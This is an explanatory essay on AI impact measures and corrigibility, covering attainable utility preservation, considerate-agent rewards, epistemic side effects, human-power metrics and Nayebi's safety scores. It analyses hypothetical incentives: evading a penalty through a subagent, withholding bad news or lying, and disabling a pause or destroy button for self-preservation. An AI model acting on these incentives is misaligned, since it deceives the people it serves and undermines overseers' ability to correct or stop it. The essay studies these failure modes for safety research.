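Suppose the grid system can protect an ageing transformer by cutting power for a night to the house where the patient on the ventilator lives. The system's auxiliary goals are to supply the factory, charge a large battery and keep its lines cool, and the cut would barely affect its ability to achieve any of them. Attainable utility preservation penalises a system for changing its own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, so the penalty for the cut is close to zero, even though the patient may die.

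Under Turner's theory, impact depends on how well the affected party can still get what they want, so the outage has an extremely large impact. The method measures the AI system rather than the people affected, a gap Turner acknowledges. In the forum discussion, TurnTrout describes the theory as an account of why people find things impactful, not as a proposal for what to build. The method is supposed to keep the system from getting in people's way even if it doesn't know what they want.

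### Why the two might move together

Turner argues that most goals require the same few things, such as energy, money and staying in operation. A system with a badly chosen goal has a reason to secure these things, and any resources it takes are no longer available to anyone else. This increases its ability to achieve its goals and reduces our ability to achieve ours, so penalizing the increase should prevent our loss. The argument doesn't depend on who we are. A system that took all the energy on Pebblia would ruin the Pebblehoarders, just as one that took all the energy on Earth would ruin us, and the same penalty would protect them.

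The argument relies on a conjecture that badly aligned goals lead to catastrophe because they give a system reasons to gain power. Turner gave the conjecture a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the penalty an 85 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe if the conjecture is true, so the chance of both is about 60 per cent. The theorems behind the conjecture rest on the unrealistic assumptions that agents act optimally and observe the whole state of their environment.

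Even if Turner's argument about catastrophes is right, it doesn't cover the outage, because the system gains no power by cutting off the patient. The link between the system's abilities and other people's is weakest when someone depends on something few others need.

Another problem, which Armstrong raises in *Subagents and impact measures*, is that a system can get around an impact measure by creating a further agent, called a subagent. A penalty on what the system can do may not cover what its subagent can do, so the system could keep its own measured abilities steady while the subagent gains power. Designers could count the subagent's abilities as the system's own, but they would need a reliable way to recognise subagents. Recognising them would matter less if the measure tracked the effect on people, since the patient loses power whichever machine cuts her off.

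### Protecting what people believe they can get

An impact measure could instead penalise a system for reducing people's attainable utility. On Turner's account, people feel an impact when their expectations change, which suggests measuring that reduction through their beliefs.

Suppose a household robot detects carbon monoxide leaking from a boiler. The tenant doesn't know about the leak and expects the rest of her life to be worth 100, but the true expected value is only 20 if she stays in the flat. If the robot warns her, she leaves and pays for a repair, and both her expectation and the true expected value become 90.

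| What the robot does | What she expects | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100 | 20 |
| Warns her | 90 | 90 |
| Says nothing about the gas and falsely tells her she has won a prize | 120 | 20 |

A measure that penalizes lowering her expectations ranks silence above a warning. If it also rewards raising them, it ranks the lie highest. The same problem arises when an AI system distracts a driver from a cliff. If he keeps thinking, he will notice the danger and lower his estimate of how well he can do, so a system that protects this estimate has a reason to stop him thinking.

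Honest news can count as harmful on this measure. News changes a calibrated person's expectations by zero on average, but that average covers all the news she might receive, and the robot already knows which news it has. It can therefore pass on good news and withhold bad news.

Measuring the true value avoids this, but the robot then needs a model of what the tenant wants and will do. A commenter replying to TurnTrout objected that without a detailed understanding of human values, a system would either do nothing or make many mistakes. The commenter added that once researchers know how to give a system that understanding, it isn't clear what the theory of impact contributes to safety.

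Matthew Barnett answered that errors may matter less in a penalty than in a goal. A system that maximises a slightly wrong goal may push the world to an extreme where the error is disastrous. If the goals in its penalty are slightly wrong, the system may only be cautious about things that are slightly wrong. A rough model of what people want could therefore be good enough for a penalty, even if it would be dangerous as a goal.

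### Considerate agents

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, build such a rough model into the reward. In their setup, a robot finishes its task and then other agents, who may be people, use the same space. The robot doesn't know exactly what they want, so it has a list of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. On its last step, it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γα₂ × F

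where γ is the discount factor and F is how good the final state s′ is for the others. On earlier steps it receives only α₁ × its own reward. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₂ at 0, the robot ignores everyone else. They define F in three ways:

- Expected value: Σ P(V) × V(s′)
- Worst case: the lowest V(s′) among the value functions that are possible
- Losses only: Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

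In one simulation, six agents enter a room through different doors, and all of them want to play with the same doll. Agent 1 goes first and has to decide where to leave it. If it uses the expected value, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it chooses the place that is best for whoever has to walk furthest. If it counts only losses, it puts the doll back where it was, since any move would make things worse for agent 6.

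Alamdari and colleagues also compared their expected-value method with one based on Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks, in which the robot considers only what it could do next itself. They tested both in a simulated kitchen, along with a robot that had no extra reward. The table lists the extra steps taken by the robot, then those taken by the next cook. Both are relative to the steps each would take to do its own task from the starting state without regard for others.

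| Scenario | No extra reward | Robot considers its own future | Robot considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next cook has an allergy | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next cook is short | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

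When the robot plans as if it will be the next cook, it cleans the kitchen but doesn't disinfect it, because it has no allergies. It also puts the salt on the top shelf, because it is tall. Planning for itself works well in Salad and Cookies, where the next cook resembles the robot, but not in the other two cases. Alamdari and colleagues didn't test attainable utility preservation here, but that method also considers only the system's own abilities, so it could have the same problem.

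The caring coefficients determine how much the robot will give up for others. In a simulation from Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues' 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate*, two agents need the same key to make a box. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second 90, so it returns the key once α₂, its caring coefficient for the second agent, is above 1/90. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. The first agent then loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so their total stays the same.

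Designers can also give each person a separate weight. In another simulation, the shortest path to an exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the robot, agent 1, gives agent 2 no weight, it takes the shortcut. If it gives agent 2 the same weight as everyone else, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which protects the garden but forces agent 3 to take the longer path too. The robot therefore can't avoid deciding whose goals count for more.

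Another weakness of the method is that people's points may not be on the same scale. The robot also has a reason never to finish if it expects the final state to be bad for others. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will still finish if every step has a negative reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and finishing is always possible. If the probabilities over value functions are wrong, the robot may do harm while trying to be considerate. The preprint suggests getting these probabilities by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but doesn't develop a way to do this. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) takes a related approach to planning and defines negative side effects by their effect on other agents' agency.

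### Side effects on what people know

A person can lose the ability to do something because she no longer knows where things are. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes to knowledge or beliefs that aren't part of a system's stated objective. A system may create false beliefs, leave people ignorant of something they used to know, or reveal a truth that does harm. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wrongly believes a shopping mall is closed. His virtual assistant tells him it's open, and he goes there and catches a disease.

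Klassen and colleagues take beliefs into account by replacing V(s) with V(h, s), where h is everything the person has observed. She decides what to do based on h, but the results depend on the true state s. For the tenant, V(h, s) is 20 if the robot says nothing and 90 if it warns her, so the robot has a reason to speak.

In another simulated kitchen test, the person can't see into closed cupboards. A robot with no extra reward puts everything in the nearest cupboard. She loses 7 points when she looks for the dishes in their old place, and if she checks only one cupboard, she never finds them. A robot that assumes she can see everything moves all the items to the cupboard that would be more convenient for her, and she loses 1 point if she wants the cooking utensils. With V(h, s), the robot gives up 4 points to put everything back where she expects it. It also walks around a wet-floor sign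 instead of knocking it over, which saves her from a fall that would lose her 10 points.

In the last test, one cupboard contains food that has expired. The robot closes the cupboard door because otherwise the person would see the food, eat it and get sick. Hiding the food is good for the person in this case, but it shows that the method doesn't reward openness as such. Klassen and colleagues point out that the method can't directly penalise a false belief, only the losses that follow from one. The robot therefore gets no penalty for a lie that never makes the person worse off by this measure.

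People can also object to being kept uninformed even when it does them little harm. Suppose a company's AI model sends the police a false tip about a murder, and the company takes weeks to notice and tell the police. The company considers the tip's impact minimal because no officer has acted on it, but the police still find the delay unacceptable.

Both judgements could be right, because the company is assessing the effects of the tip, while the police are objecting to how long the company took to discover the mistake and tell them. Attainable utility preservation would probably give the tip a small penalty, since sending a web form barely changes what a model can do, but that penalty wouldn't address the police's complaint.

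### Measuring human power

Another approach is to protect people's ability to achieve many possible goals, without trying to find out which goals they have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if she had it, and the sum runs over all possible goals. The unit is the bit. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, she has four goals that she can achieve half the time. Her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

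The probabilities allow for human mistakes. A person with a thousand buttons may often press the wrong one, so adding options eventually reduces her power. The robot therefore needs to model how people behave when they have a given goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal they have.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulation where a locked door separated a person from her destination. They didn't tell the robot where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This approach goes beyond avoiding impact, because the robot's only objective was to increase her power.

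To combine several people's power, a later paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, starts from axioms, such as a preference for transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. These lead to

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose everyone has 1 bit and the robot takes away one person's last choice, leaving her with 0. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person can make up for this, but large enough gains to two others can. In general, the rule protects her against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others. If a million other homes on the grid stood to gain, protecting the patient in this way would require a ξ of about 20.

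Heitzig and Potham note that attainable utility preservation and reachability measures are defined from the AI system's perspective and don't measure human capability. But a measure of human power leaves out the AI system's own power. For example, a robot that does research for people might gain more power from its discoveries than they do, because only the robot understands some of them, and the measure doesn't penalise this.

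The robot also has reasons to keep itself running. In Heitzig and Potham's model, it usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good if it were destroyed. It may also disable the pause button if it considers its help very valuable. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this made them cooperate better and so achieve more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between people's beliefs about how others behave and the robot's own model of that behaviour.

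One of their other suggestions is to make the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random. This would help with the grid, because the system would have a reason to keep people from depending on it completely, for instance by training new engineers.

### Obedience and truth as separate goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't ask one measure to do everything. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi gives an assistant five separate scores, in order of priority:

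1. Waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. Keeping the off switch working
3. Making only true statements
4. Having a low impact
5. Doing the task

The weights are far enough apart that task reward can't compensate for a breach of the safety requirements. The impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an assistant that can't observe everything:

Penalty = (1/k) Σ |E[uᵢ] before the action − E[uᵢ] after it|

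Here u₁ to uₖ are auxiliary utilities, and the expectations come from the assistant's beliefs about the state of the world, not the human's.

Nayebi proves that in a one-step model, the best policy for such an assistant always asks for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. Over several steps, the probability of a violation has an upper limit that depends on how accurately the assistant has learned the scores and how well it plans. Corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee that people benefit, so Nayebi also assumes an overseer who switches the assistant off whenever stopping looks better than continuing.

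A separate score for truth removes the reward for lying to the tenant, but it may not remove the reward for silence. The score is +1 if every statement the assistant makes is true, so an assistant that never mentions the carbon monoxide still gets +1 as long as everything it does say is true.

Approval also protects the overseer more directly than anyone else. If the factory's owner understands the emissions and approves them, a corrigible system can go ahead, and the residents have no say. The low-impact score might discourage the emissions, but only if one of the auxiliary utilities depends on air quality.

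### Can an impact measure avoid assumptions about values?

Pessimists argue that an impact measure can't be defined without relying on human values, because someone has to decide which changes count. Designers want the measure to ignore the air that a robot pushes aside. They could limit it to changes people can perceive, but it would then miss carbon monoxide, a deadly gas that people can't see or smell. To count the gas but not the harmless draughts, designers need to know that people want to stay alive.

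People make similar judgements when a system fails. The trainer of a self-driving car might consider a crash tragic but acceptable, and an attempt to cover it up unacceptable. A commenter on Turner's posts argued that we can't consistently separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring human values.

Turner replied that people are too quick to conclude that a problem requires information about values. Building a system that does only small things shouldn't require a complete account of what is good, even if the obvious way to describe one is to list every bad thing it mustn't do. The experiments with random auxiliary goals support this to some extent, since the goals didn't describe the side effects the penalty prevented.

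Turner also suggested, with low confidence, that designers may have to choose two of three things: large effects, no need to specify in advance what the world consists of, and few assumptions about values. Attainable utility preservation gives up large effects. That may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but a system that supplies a million homes can't do its job without large effects.

The other proposals also depend on values, even when they don't specify people's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham count every possible goal equally, so the result depends on how finely the designers divide up the goals. If the designers list one goal for breathing and a thousand for how to light the living room, the measure may treat losing the lamps in a power cut as worse than losing the ventilator. Alamdari and colleagues have to choose how much weight to give each person, and in Nayebi's proposal the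 designers have to choose who can approve an action.

A useful impact measure probably won't be completely neutral, but it only needs assumptions that are easier to get right than a full account of human values. The grid's designers don't have to know everything patients want in order to forbid the system to cut off any home with life-support equipment unless a backup supply is running. They would still need a list of these homes, and it might not include the home of a patient who left hospital yesterday.
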